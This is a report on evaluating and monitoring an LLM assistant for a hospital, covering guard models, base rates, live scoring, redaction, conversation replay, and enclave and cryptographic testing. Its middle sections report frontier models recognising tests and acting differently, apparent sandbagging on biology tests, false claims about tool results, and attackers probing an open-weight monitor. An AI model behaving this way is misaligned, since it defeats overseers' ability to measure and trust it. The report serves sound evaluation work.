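| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8 billion | Eight kinds of harm, plus jailbreaks in requests | 68.8 or 81.3 | 84.1 | 455 ms |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 | 8 billion | Harm, unsupported claims, faulty tool calls, the owner's own rules | 83 | – | – |
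| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 21 billion | Whatever the owner's written policy forbids | 82.9 | – | – |
| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | 14 kinds of harm and 11 jailbreak strategies | 69.0 | 82.7 | 43 ms |

Small differences in this table mean little. Developers tested their own models, and the scores Zaratiana and colleagues report for rival guard models match the Qwen team's to the decimal place, so the two papers are probably not independent checks.

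Qwen3Guard has two F1 scores for requests because it can also label text "controversial". A strict setting treats controversial text as unsafe, and a loose one treats it as safe. On OpenAI's set, the loose setting scored 81.3 and the strict one 68.8. On Aegis, another public set, the strict setting scored higher, with 91.4 against 76.0. The guard was the same each time, so F1 partly measures how closely a guard's definition of unsafe matches the benchmark's.

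Size predicts neither accuracy nor speed well. ShieldGemma is the largest model in the table but is faster than the 8-billion-weight Qwen3Guard, because it writes a single "yes" or "no" while Qwen3Guard writes several lines. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that guards of 1 to 8 billion weights took 29 to 68 milliseconds to label a text directly, and that writing an explanation of the verdict added 218 to 245 milliseconds in the paper's own guard.

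Compressing a guard to save memory doesn't always make it faster. In a test of 100 prompts, *Benchmarking LLAMA Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 For LLM Applications* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3 with 8 billion weights took about 0.17 seconds per prompt and caught 33 threats. A compressed version took 0.42 seconds and caught 28. The 1-billion-weight version caught 76 and was slightly faster than the uncompressed 8-billion-weight model.

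Granite Guardian can check whether a text is supported by its source documents, with a balanced accuracy of 0.76. This can catch problems outside the usual categories, such as a letter that reports consent the patient never gave. Gpt-oss-safeguard applies any policy the owner writes. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the larger version has 117 billion weights but uses only 5.1 billion for each token, and it fits on one H100 graphics card. When OpenAI gave the models several policies at once, the larger one applied all of them correctly to 46.3% of items and the smaller one to 43.6%. This scoring is strict, but the results suggest testing each new rule separately.

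Newer guards are adding similar features. *TRACE* (2026) lists YuFeng-XGuard, a 2026 model that explains its verdicts and accepts custom categories. It comes in versions with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters.

Language may rule out some of these options for a German hospital. IBM Research trained and tested Granite Guardian only in English. Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages, and German makes up about 3% of its training data.

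Medical language also causes errors. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* found that small versions of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma each blocked more than 98% of harmful medical questions, but Llama Guard also blocked 6.4% of harmless clinical questions and ShieldGemma blocked 1.3%. At those rates, if doctors asked 2,000 harmless questions a day, Llama Guard would wrongly block 128 and ShieldGemma 26. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of a guard for Taiwanese use, reports from field experience that false alarms substantially degraded the user experience and raised maintenance costs.

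### One per cent of a million

False alarms matter even more when harmful answers are rare. Take an application that writes 1,000,000 answers a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its guard catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. That is a realistic rate: a guard in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) wrongly flagged between 1.1% and 1.4% of the prompts in seven harmless test sets, depending on the model it was built on. The daily number of flags would be

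0.90 × 100 + 0.01 × 999,900 = 90 + 9,999 = 10,089

Only 90 of the 10,089 flags (0.9%) are correct. If the guard blocks everything it flags, it stops 90 harmful answers and 9,999 harmless ones, and ten harmful answers still get through. If people review the flags instead, at a minute each, the work takes 168 hours, or an eight-hour day for 21 people.

The same guard would have an F1 of 94% on a benchmark where half the items were unsafe. Its F1 on this traffic is under 2%, because F1 depends on how common harmful answers are. For half of its flags to be right here, the guard could wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 safe answers.

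Published error rates can be much higher than 1%. According to Hugging Face (2025), Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of unsafe English answers in Meta's own test and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones. At that rate, the application would get about 110,000 false flags a day. Ordinary traffic is probably easier to classify than Meta's test, but an owner has to measure the error rates on its own users' conversations.

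A small private application can raise few enough flags for a person to review them all. If the hospital's assistant writes 2,000 answers a day with the same error rates, the guard raises about 20 flags a day, and a doctor can read every one. A harmful answer would appear about once every five days.

### A fast guard and a slow judge

A judge that works well for overnight tests may be far too slow for live traffic. A language model that takes several seconds to check each answer against a medical policy can finish 2,000 test answers by morning, but a doctor would notice that wait after every question. The cost also grows with traffic. A hosted judge that costs $3 for 2,000 answers would cost $1,500 a day for a million daily answers, or nearly $550,000 a year.

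Guard models are much cheaper to run. In Zaratiana and colleagues' tests on one graphics card, Qwen3Guard-8B scored 19 texts a second and GLiGuard scored 253. At those speeds, scoring a million answers would take Qwen3Guard-8B about 15 hours and GLiGuard about 66 minutes. An owner would still need spare capacity for busy periods, when answers arrive faster than the daily average.

In two-stage scoring, a fast guard checks every answer and a slow judge checks only those the guard flags. Suppose the judge keeps 90% of the harmful answers it receives and clears 98% of the safe ones. From the 10,089 flagged answers, about 1% of the traffic, it keeps 81 harmful answers and about 200 safe ones. Reviewers then have about 281 answers to read, 29% of them harmful, instead of 10,089.

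Real results would probably be worse, because the guard and the judge may make errors on the same answers. The slow judge can't recover the ten harmful answers that the guard missed, and it misses another nine. The fast guard should therefore have a low threshold for flagging answers, so that it misses few harmful ones and the slow judge can remove the extra false alarms.

OpenAI runs evaluators on live traffic for its own frontier models. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), small, fast classifiers pick out content on subjects such as biology and self-harm, and a larger model called Safety Reasoner then reviews it. Sometimes the review runs in the background so users don't have to wait, and OpenAI can still step in if the review finds something unsafe. In some recent launches, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of the total computing. A hospital is unlikely to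 need that much, but careful live checking can be a significant expense.

### Sampling finished conversations

For sampling, the application saves each conversation when it ends, and a program decides at random whether to score it. A judge or a doctor then reads the whole conversation, including the documents and tool calls, and records a label. The scoring can happen hours later, so the judge can be slow.

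A simple random sample catches few harmful answers when harm is rare. A 1% sample of the million answers contains 10,000 answers and, on average, one harmful one, and on 37% of days it contains none. If the guard from the example checked this sample, it would raise about 100 false alarms for each real one.

It is more efficient to oversample, which means choosing a larger share of the answers that the guard flagged. Suppose doctors label 1,000 flagged answers and 1,000 unflagged ones, and find nine harmful answers, all of them flagged. The raw result is 9 in 2,000, or 0.45%, which is 45 times the true rate. To correct this, the owner weights each harmful answer by how many answers it stands for:

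estimated harmful answers = Σ 1/pᵢ

The sum covers the harmful answers the doctors found, and pᵢ is answer i's chance of being sampled. Each flagged answer had about a 1 in 10 chance, so each of the nine represents about ten answers, and the estimate is 91.

This is a good estimate of the harm that the guard catches, but it provides almost no information about the harm that the guard misses. The doctors read only 1,000 of the 989,911 unflagged answers and found none harmful, so as many as 3,000 of the unflagged answers could still be harmful. If they had found one, it would have represented 990 answers and raised the estimate from 91 to 1,081.

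Answers that the guard almost flagged are a sensible place to look for missed harm. The owner might read 10% of the flagged answers, 2% of the near misses and 0.1% of the rest. Every answer must have some chance of being selected, because weighting can't account for a group that nobody reads.

This works only if near misses contain more harm than low-scoring answers. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), several guards had almost the same F1, but the scores from WildGuard and Qwen3Guard were less reliable as probabilities. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) recommends having people review more of the kinds of answer for which a judge's ratings are hard to predict. If a judge rather than doctors labels the sample, the owner also has to correct for the judge's errors, as in an offline test.

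### Traces, queues and alerts

Live scoring needs a trace of each conversation, which is a record of what happened, divided into timed steps called spans. A trace of one letter might have spans for the guard's check of the request, the document search, the model's answer, the guard's check of that answer, and the tool call that sends the letter.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for such records, defines fields for messages, tool calls and their results, and an evaluator's label and score. A hospital that uses these fields can change its monitoring program without rewriting the application. Tools that follow the standard should leave out message text by default, so the hospital has to turn on text recording for the answers it wants to score.

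The OpenTelemetry standard is still changing. According to Greptime (2026), version 1.37 renamed the field that identifies the model's provider, and version 1.38 added an event for evaluation results. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved these definitions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had not published an official release by late August. If an update renames a field, a chart that uses the old name can go empty, and someone may read the empty chart as a day without problems.

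To sample live traffic, the application puts finished conversations in a queue, and the judge scores them as fast as it can. When the queue gets too long, the application should drop conversations at random and count how many it dropped. If it drops the ones that take longest to score, the results will leave out long conversations, which may be the riskiest.

If the guard can block answers, the owner has to decide what happens when it crashes or takes too long. The application can fail open (show the answer unchecked) or fail closed (withhold it). The hospital could withhold letters, since a letter can wait. But when a doctor is looking up a dose in an emergency, an outage might do more harm than a rare bad answer, so the application could show the answer with a warning that the check did not run. It should count these cases, partly because an attacker could send very long requests to make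 the guard time out.

Changing the guard's threshold changes the number of flags even if the assistant behaves as before. The application should save the guard's raw score as well as its verdict, so the owner can work out what the old threshold would have flagged. Each result also needs the same version records as an offline test, plus the versions of the guard and its policy. A new guard can run in shadow mode for a week, scoring real answers without blocking any, while doctors read the cases where it disagrees with the old one.

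In the million-answer example, the daily number of flags varies by about 100 by chance alone. If harmful answers doubled from 100 to 200, the guard would raise only 89 more flags, too few to notice in the daily total. Alerts work better on the flags that remain after the slow judge, which total about 281 a day and vary by about 17. The same doubling adds 81 to that total, which is hard to miss. Real traffic also changes with weekdays and holidays, so the owner should compare Mondays with Mondays. Some events, such as disclosing another patient's record, should trigger an alert every time.

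### Limiting what the logs expose

When the guard, the judge and the stored traces are all in the hospital's network, live scoring gives no outside company access to the conversations. But it creates new copies of them, which engineers may be able to read if they can open the traces. The hospital can limit this by letting only a few doctors read full conversations and showing engineers only scores and timings. Even a label can be sensitive, since "self-harm" next to a patient's number reveals a lot about that patient.

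Deleting copies quickly makes the biggest difference. At 2,000 answers a day, a year of answers is 730,000. If the hospital keeps only the 20 flagged answers and a 1% sample each day, and deletes them after 14 days, it holds about 560 at any time. But it then can't score last month's answers with a better guard, or look up an answer when a patient complains three months later. It can keep confirmed incidents for longer under tighter access controls.

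Redaction removes names and other identifying details before storage, but an evaluator may need those details to detect a privacy violation. One of Qwen3Guard's categories, for example, covers the unauthorised sharing of names, addresses and medical records. Suppose the assistant gives a patient's new address to her former husband, and the redaction program replaces it with "[ADDRESS]". The stored response then looks identical to a safe draft in which the assistant itself wrote "[ADDRESS]". A crude program might also remove an age or a dose that looks like part of an identity number, which would hide a dosing error.

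The hospital can avoid much of this by scoring first and redacting afterwards. The guard scores the original answer while it is still in memory, and the application then stores a redacted copy with the score. Replacing each name with a consistent stand-in, such as "Person 1" for the patient and "Person 2" for her former husband, lets later readers see who received whose address. The redaction program should also shift all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, so that the time between two doses stays correct. Redaction programs miss some names, so the copies still need protection.

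Published guard scores don't include the effect of redaction, so the hospital should measure it. Doctors can label a few hundred original answers, and the judge can score each one before and after redaction. If the judge caught 45 of 50 unsafe answers in the originals and 36 in the redacted copies, redaction would have cut its sensitivity from 90% to 72%. The hospital should calculate this drop separately for privacy problems and medical errors, because redaction may hide most privacy problems from the judge but leave dosing errors easy to see.

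## Do tests before release predict behaviour in use?

Tests before release are better at ranking models than at predicting how often a model will do harm in use. Most test sets contain a far higher share of dangerous requests than real traffic does, users write differently from testers, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. Rerunning real conversations through the new model gives more realistic forecasts, although in OpenAI's largest trial one forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

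### Why the two scores differ

Testers choose hard cases because ordinary requests produce too few failures to study. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports scores on prompts built around cases that the company's existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. OpenAI also runs these tests without the product's other safeguards, so the live application may block some answers that count as failures in the test.

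Doctors also type hurried notes rather than the full sentences testers use. A doctor might type "pcm max 20kg?" to ask for a child's paracetamol dose, and mention the child's liver disease two messages later. A doctor who gets a refusal may rephrase the question until the assistant answers, whereas most benchmarks don't follow up after a refusal.

The application also changes after the test. The hospital adds documents, edits the system prompt and gets more questions about flu in winter. OpenAI's researchers saw this kind of drift in ChatGPT. For a typical kind of bad answer, the rate varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. Updates to the system prompt and other settings probably caused part of the variation.

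### Correcting for the mix of requests

An owner can correct for the excess of dangerous prompts by weighting each category by its share of real traffic:

expected rate in use = Σ (category's share of traffic × failure rate in that category)

Suppose the hospital's assistant gives unsafe answers to 8% of requests about controlled drugs, which make up 1% of traffic, and to 0.1% of all other requests. A test with equal numbers of prompts from the two groups reports

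(8% + 0.1%) / 2 = 4.05%

but the expected rate in use is

0.01 × 8% + 0.99 × 0.1% = 0.08% + 0.099% ≈ 0.18%

At 2,000 answers a day, the test score suggests 81 unsafe answers daily, when doctors would actually get three or four.

More than half of those failures would come from ordinary requests, because there are so many of them. The 0.1% therefore matters as much as the 8%, and it is harder to measure. If the hospital found one failure in 1,000 ordinary prompts, the true rate for such requests could plausibly be anywhere from 0.003% to 0.56%. Even if the 8% were exact, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.08% to 0.63%.

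The calculation assumes that the test prompts in each category resemble the real requests in that category. If the tester wrote blunt demands for opioids but the doctors ask how to reduce a cancer patient's dose, the 8% may not apply. The calculation also assumes that the judge labels answers correctly, that the live application matches the test copy, and that the traffic shares are right and stay the same. If the hospital opened a pain clinic and controlled drugs rose to 3% of requests, the expected rate would nearly double, to 0.34%, even though the model hadn't changed.

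### When a model recognises the test

Reweighting can't correct for a model that recognises it is being tested (called evaluation awareness) and behaves differently as a result. The evidence below comes from frontier models. Many of them write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can search it for remarks about being tested.

In September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked that it was being tested or refused to answer about 13% of the time, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal signals linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less often and sometimes misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests explained only part of its good scores.

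OpenAI has since found the opposite effect. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar real situations. The test measured whether an agent respects warnings it comes across during a task. The real situations came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. But success depended on the model's guess about the purpose of the test. The model succeeded 61.3% of the time when its reasoning correctly identified the purpose as respecting warnings, but only 22.8%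 of the time when it took the test to be about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because it treated the warning as a trick to ignore.

An experiment by Hsu and Arnesen supports this explanation. Telling the agent only that it was being evaluated didn't change its performance significantly, but naming the right purpose raised its score substantially, and naming a wrong one lowered it. The test cases matched real ones only approximately, and six models from one company are a small sample. Still, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing them.

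Newer models seem to recognise tests more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Thezvi suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra also held back on some biology tests, but this is a guess based on uneven scores. Researchers may be missing many cases, since a model can recognise a test without writing that it has done so. Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that its models may be aware of tests more consistently than its researchers believe, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

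None of these results show how an 8-billion-parameter model tuned on patient letters would behave. Such a model may not write out any reasoning, so the hospital would have no reasoning to search. It could instead check its test prompts by mixing 200 of them with 200 real requests and asking a local language model to tell them apart. If the local model sorts nearly all of them correctly, the test prompts don't look like doctors' requests and need rewriting, whether or not the assistant itself would notice the difference.

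### Replaying real conversations

Another way to make a test realistic is to use real conversations. OpenAI described this approach in December 2025 under the name "production evaluations". *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) developed it further and compared its forecasts with what happened after release.

Researchers picked user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, kept each conversation up to that message and deleted the rest. The unreleased model then wrote the next answer. A judge model checked the answers for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, and the share of bad answers became the forecast for behaviour after release. Once the model was released, the same judge checked its live answers. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4.

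The detection exercise suggested for the hospital shows why replay is attractive. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts in each group of ordinary tests as tests, often because of exam-style questions or requests for a particular file. It classified only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests.

The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in bad answers per 100,000. The first column of numbers shows the rate for GPT-5.2, the previous model in the comparison.

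| Kind of bad answer | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| False statements about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

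In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The forecast for this behaviour was too low by a factor of 21.

The researchers also compared replay with OpenAI's sets of difficult prompts across three model releases. When the live rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least half, replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a failure rate of 0.0% on those prompts, so they predicted no change.

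Replay had more trouble beating a forecast of no change. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average. It was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half. Replay is therefore probably more useful to a hospital moving to a new base model than to one retraining the same model on a few more letters.

Williams and colleagues improved their method after GPT-5.4 came out, so these weren't quite forecasts made before release, but they froze the new forecasts before looking at the live results. They later corrected two errors in their comparison figures. Both errors had favoured their method.

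The largest errors came mostly from the replay software. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, the rates should have matched live use, but the worst categories were far off. The researchers estimate that with a perfect copy of the live system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. An owner can run the same check by replaying conversations with the model already in use. If the replayed rate differs from the live one, the replay set-up needs fixing before anyone tests a new model with it.

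Replay also can't find failures that are too rare to appear in its sample. A disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a replay of one million. Old conversations may lack the kinds of request that people start making when a new model can do more.

The main gap for private applications is that the ChatGPT study left out business customers' conversations, traffic from other companies' applications and any conversation with an attached file. The study is good evidence about consumer chats with large models, but only indirect evidence about a small tuned model that summarises attached patient records.

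### Replays with tools, and replays with public conversations

An assistant that uses tools is harder to replay, because an untested model could take real actions, such as sending letters. Williams and colleagues had a second language model imitate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. Another model then tried to pick the real run from each pair of real and simulated runs. At first, it mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original record, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The error rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

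OpenAI used this kind of simulation before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. On more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the new model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But a model can recognise even real tasks as tests if the simulated tools give contradictory results, and OpenAI expects newer models to get better at noticing this.

An outside assessor usually has no private conversations to replay. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, instead used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. They replayed about 100,000 of these with five OpenAI models. For the three newest models, the forecasts were wrong by a factor of about three on average. Errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to tool use,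 such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

That makes public conversations a reasonable starting point for a general chat assistant, but probably a poor one for the hospital. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. For the hospital, an assessor would need a public set of medical conversations, and somebody would have to check forecasts based on it against a real hospital's results.

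### A replay inside the hospital

The hospital can run the whole replay on its own network. The new adapter answers old requests, using the documents as they were at the time and stand-in tools that can't send anything. A local judge model labels the answers, and staff see only the totals. Doctors still have to read a small sample of the answers to measure the judge's errors.

OpenAI automatically removed identifying details before replaying conversations, and it used only conversations from people who allow the company to use their data to improve its models. The hospital's case is harder because the conversations are about patients, who took no part in them. The hospital needs to determine whether it may reuse patients' records for testing, even if the data stays inside the hospital.

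A replay also needs enough conversations. Under the deletion rule suggested earlier, the hospital would hold about 560 answers at any time, only 280 of them from a random sample. If a replay of those 280 found no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.1%. A sample of that size is enough to reveal an adapter that misreports patients' consent in one letter out of 20. It would almost certainly miss a fault as rare as calculator hacking was in GPT-5.4, at about 35 in 100,000.

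Running the old and new adapters side by side would give a much larger sample without keeping more records. For two weeks, each request could go to both adapters, with doctors seeing only the old one's answer. The judge would label the new answer while it was still in memory, and the hospital would store only the label. That would cover 28,000 requests, and a fault as common as calculator hacking would appear in about ten of them. Running both adapters would take roughly twice the computing.

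### Summaries of grouped conversations

Live conversations can also help testers decide what to test. In December 2024, Anthropic described a tool for this called Clio. A language model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Clio then groups similar descriptions, and a model gives each group a title and a summary. Clio drops groups that are too small, and another model checks the summaries for private details. Analysts can then see what people use the assistant for without reading individual conversations.

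A hospital with a similar tool might learn that 6% of requests concern children's doses, while its test set has no questions about them. A tester could then write such questions about invented children. The group sizes also give the traffic shares for reweighting, but sorting errors matter for small groups. Suppose 1% of requests concern controlled drugs. If the software found 90% of these and wrongly put 1% of all other requests in the same group, it would report a share of 1.9%. The expected failure rate in the earlier example would then be 0.25% instead of 0.18%.

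Dropping small groups protects patients with unusual histories but also hides rare events. If the assistant once gave a patient's address to her former husband, that conversation would probably go unnoticed in a large group labelled something like "drafting replies to relatives". Privacy also depends on language models leaving out private details, which they sometimes fail to do.

In 2025, researchers at Google proposed a similar system, Urania, with a firmer privacy guarantee. It uses differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single conversation can change the published summaries by more than a fixed amount. The noise also makes the summaries less detailed. A small hospital would lose more detail than a large chat service, because the same amount of noise distorts a group of 50 conversations far more than a group of 50,000.

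### Limiting what a provider can look for

Clio needs conversations to analyse, but some business customers insist on zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider doesn't store their conversations. The provider can then check only one request at a time. It can't notice a series of harmless-looking questions that together form a dangerous plan, or an attack that builds up slowly over a session.

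A proposal called "ZDR-lite" would let the provider keep the conversations without being able to read them. The provider encrypts them with a key that only an enclave holds. The customer and provider both sign a plan that specifies what the monitoring may look for, which open-weight model it uses and what it may output. The enclave first checks the provider's question against its published monitoring policy, so a question about bioweapons could pass but one about users' political views would not. The model then reads the conversations, and ordinary code limits the output, in the strictest case to a single yes or no. Attestation lets the customer check that the enclave is running the agreed code.

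This would give a hospital that uses a hosted model something it could check, instead of a promise about monitoring. The proposal's developers have built a working prototype, which they describe as basic. They also acknowledge that the name is slightly misleading, because the provider does retain data. Anyone who broke the enclave's protection could read conversations that a true zero-retention service would have deleted.

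The limit on output also reduces what testers can learn. A weekly yes or no reveals almost nothing about patients, but it doesn't show testers which questions the assistant gets wrong. A count from 0 to 1,000 for each kind of harm would be much more useful, but it would release about ten bits per category each week instead of one bit in total.

Because the monitoring model is open-weight, an attacker can test different wordings on a copy until one gets past it. False alarms need a separate procedure, since the provider's staff can't read the conversation. The developers suggest that the flagged customer submit more context or a follow-up question, which the enclave would evaluate under the same kind of signed plan.

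The signed plan covers only what happens inside the enclave. A provider could follow it exactly and still run a second, undisclosed monitor on the same conversations before encrypting them. To rule that out, the developers suggest that an outside auditor with access to the provider's systems periodically check how those systems handle the data.

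## How can an owner and an outside assessor keep their secrets from each other?

An owner and an assessor can run the test inside an enclave, whose encrypted memory neither side can read. In 2026 Google DeepMind and several partners tested a secret model with secret prompts this way. The extra computing is usually manageable, but agreeing on the software and the contracts takes a lot of work. No published trial has used the method on a small, private fine-tuned model or on a complete application.

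Suppose an outside assessor wants to test the hospital's tuned model with the same 2,000 prompts it uses on other hospitals' models. The hospital must not learn the prompts, and the assessor must not get a copy of the adapter.

### Promises, hardware or cryptography

In *TRUCE*, Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) compared five ways to run a test with secret prompts and built software that supports all of them. Three depend on trust. The assessor can send its prompts to the hospital's server and trust the hospital not to reuse them, the hospital can give the assessor its adapter and trust the assessor with it, or both can send their material to a third party they trust. The other two use an enclave or cryptography to replace most of this trust.

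People can break such promises by accident. Rajore and colleagues cite a survey of papers that tested OpenAI's closed models through ordinary interfaces, whose terms let the company train on users' conversations. The survey estimated that researchers had exposed 4.7 million test items from 263 benchmarks this way. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods of outside testing protect the assessor's secrets especially poorly.

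A contract may still be good enough for a single test. The assessor could write 300 prompts for this hospital, send them to the hospital's server and never use them again. Testing 50 hospitals this way would take much more work, because the assessor would need 50 sets of equally difficult prompts to get comparable scores.

### Calculating with numbers that neither side knows

Secure multi-party computation lets two parties calculate with numbers that they keep from each other. Suppose the model has to multiply a number x from the assessor's prompt by a weight w from the hospital's adapter. The assessor splits x into two random-looking parts that add up to x, keeps one and sends the other to the hospital. The hospital splits w in the same way. Each side can add the parts it holds without contacting the other, but multiplying takes some preparation. Before the test, both sides receive parts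 of three more numbers: a and b, which are random, and c, which equals ab. They then reveal only the differences d = x − a and e = w − b, which look random because a and b are. The product is

xw = c + db + ea + de

and each side can calculate its own part of the right-hand side. A language model needs billions of these multiplications for every token. Other steps, such as turning scores into probabilities, need many more rounds of messages.

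In 2024, Rajore and colleagues measured the overhead of these protections on machines with one H100 graphics card each. They ran each model without protection, in an enclave, and with a cryptographic protocol called SIGMA. The times for each language model come from ten samples of 100 tokens.

| Model | Seconds per sample, unprotected | In an enclave | With cryptography | Data exchanged with cryptography, full test |
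|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 0.0014 | 0.0016 | 1.3 | 1,442 GB |
| Airavata (tuned for Hindi) | 0.0083 | 0.0085 | 12.2 | 75,711 GB |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0530 | 0.0535 | 12.3 | 198,997 GB |

For Llama-2-7B, the enclave added about 1% to the running time, while cryptography made the test about 230 times slower. The full test had 5,153 samples, so it would take under five minutes in the enclave and nearly 18 hours with cryptography. With cryptography, the two machines would also have to exchange about 39 GB per sample, which would take 18 days for the whole test over a 1-gigabit office connection.

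In that benchmark, the model predicts a single word. A model that writes a letter has to repeat the calculation for every token, so a 200-token letter takes roughly 200 times as much computation.

### What cryptography costs now

Newer protocols are faster but still far too slow for most safety tests. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 62 systems published since 2022. Excluding partial encryption and models that use only some of their weights for each token, the largest model any of these systems had run had 13 billion weights, a record set in 2024.

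The table gives their figures for SIGMA and three other well-known systems. PUMA splits the numbers among three parties. BumbleBee uses two parties and combines splitting with homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted numbers. NEXUS uses only homomorphic encryption.

| System | Time per token, 7–13 billion weights | Projected time per token, 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | 23–38 seconds, without preparation | about 2 minutes |
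| PUMA | 164 seconds | about 27 minutes |
| BumbleBee | 832 seconds | about 2.3 hours |
| NEXUS, 32 requests at once | 52 seconds | about 7.6 minutes |
| NEXUS, one request | about 28 minutes | about 4 hours |

The table can't be used to rank the systems, because they ran on different hardware and protected different things. Das and colleagues checked all 1,891 pairs of systems and found only one pair whose published results were directly comparable. Other papers give different figures for the same systems. *From Models to Services* (2026) puts PUMA at about five minutes per token, and *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) puts BumbleBee at about eight.

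Even the best speed, 23 seconds per token, is too slow for the hospital. A 200-token letter would take 77 minutes, and 2,000 letters would take 106 days. With BumbleBee, the same 2,000 letters would take more than ten years.

SIGMA's time also leaves out the preparation, in which a separate party must supply between 255 and 419 GB of random material before each pass through the model. Sending 255 GB over a fast 9.4-gigabit link takes about 3.6 minutes, which is longer than the pass itself. *FuseFSS* (2026) reduces both the running time and the amount of prepared material by only about a quarter compared with SIGMA on BERT-large, a model far smaller than the hospital's.

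Homomorphic encryption would let the hospital keep the adapter on its own server. The assessor would send encrypted prompts and decrypt the answers itself. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a model the same size as the hospital's this way on one H100 card. Processing a 128-token input took 366 seconds, compared with 1,652 seconds using an earlier method. However, the system protects only the prompt. Fan and colleagues treat the weights as public, so they don't promise that the encrypted results reveal nothing about an adapter.

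A test that needs only one token per answer, such as picking from four options, is more realistic. At 23 seconds each, 2,000 answers would take about 13 hours, plus preparation. But such a test would show little about the letters the assistant writes.

### How an enclave works

An enclave uses hardware to keep the secrets and runs at close to normal speed. Trask, Messing and colleagues explain in *Double Blind Evals* (2026), the technical paper on Google DeepMind's pilot, that the protection starts at the factory, where the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses these numbers to derive a private key for signing statements. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

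When the enclave starts, the chip creates a separate key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The chip destroys this key when the enclave stops. Someone who removed the memory would find only scrambled data.

Language models usually run on a graphics card, so the protection has to cover the card too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how the processor and the card encrypt the traffic between them. The card also produces its own signed report.

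Encrypted memory doesn't protect secrets if the program inside sends them out, so both sides need to know exactly which software is running, from the firmware and operating system up to the test program. As the enclave starts, each layer of software calculates a hash of the next layer before handing over control, a step called measurement. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the software changes.

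The chip then signs a report containing the hashes, a step called attestation. The assessor supplies a fresh random number for the report, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. The report also contains a public key that the enclave created at start-up. The assessor sends its prompts over an encrypted connection tied to that key, so only the enclave that produced the report can read them.

The assessor can't learn what the software does from a hash alone. It also needs the source code and a way to confirm that the running program came from it. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical file, and so the same hash. Either the assessor or someone it trusts can compile the code to check the hash.

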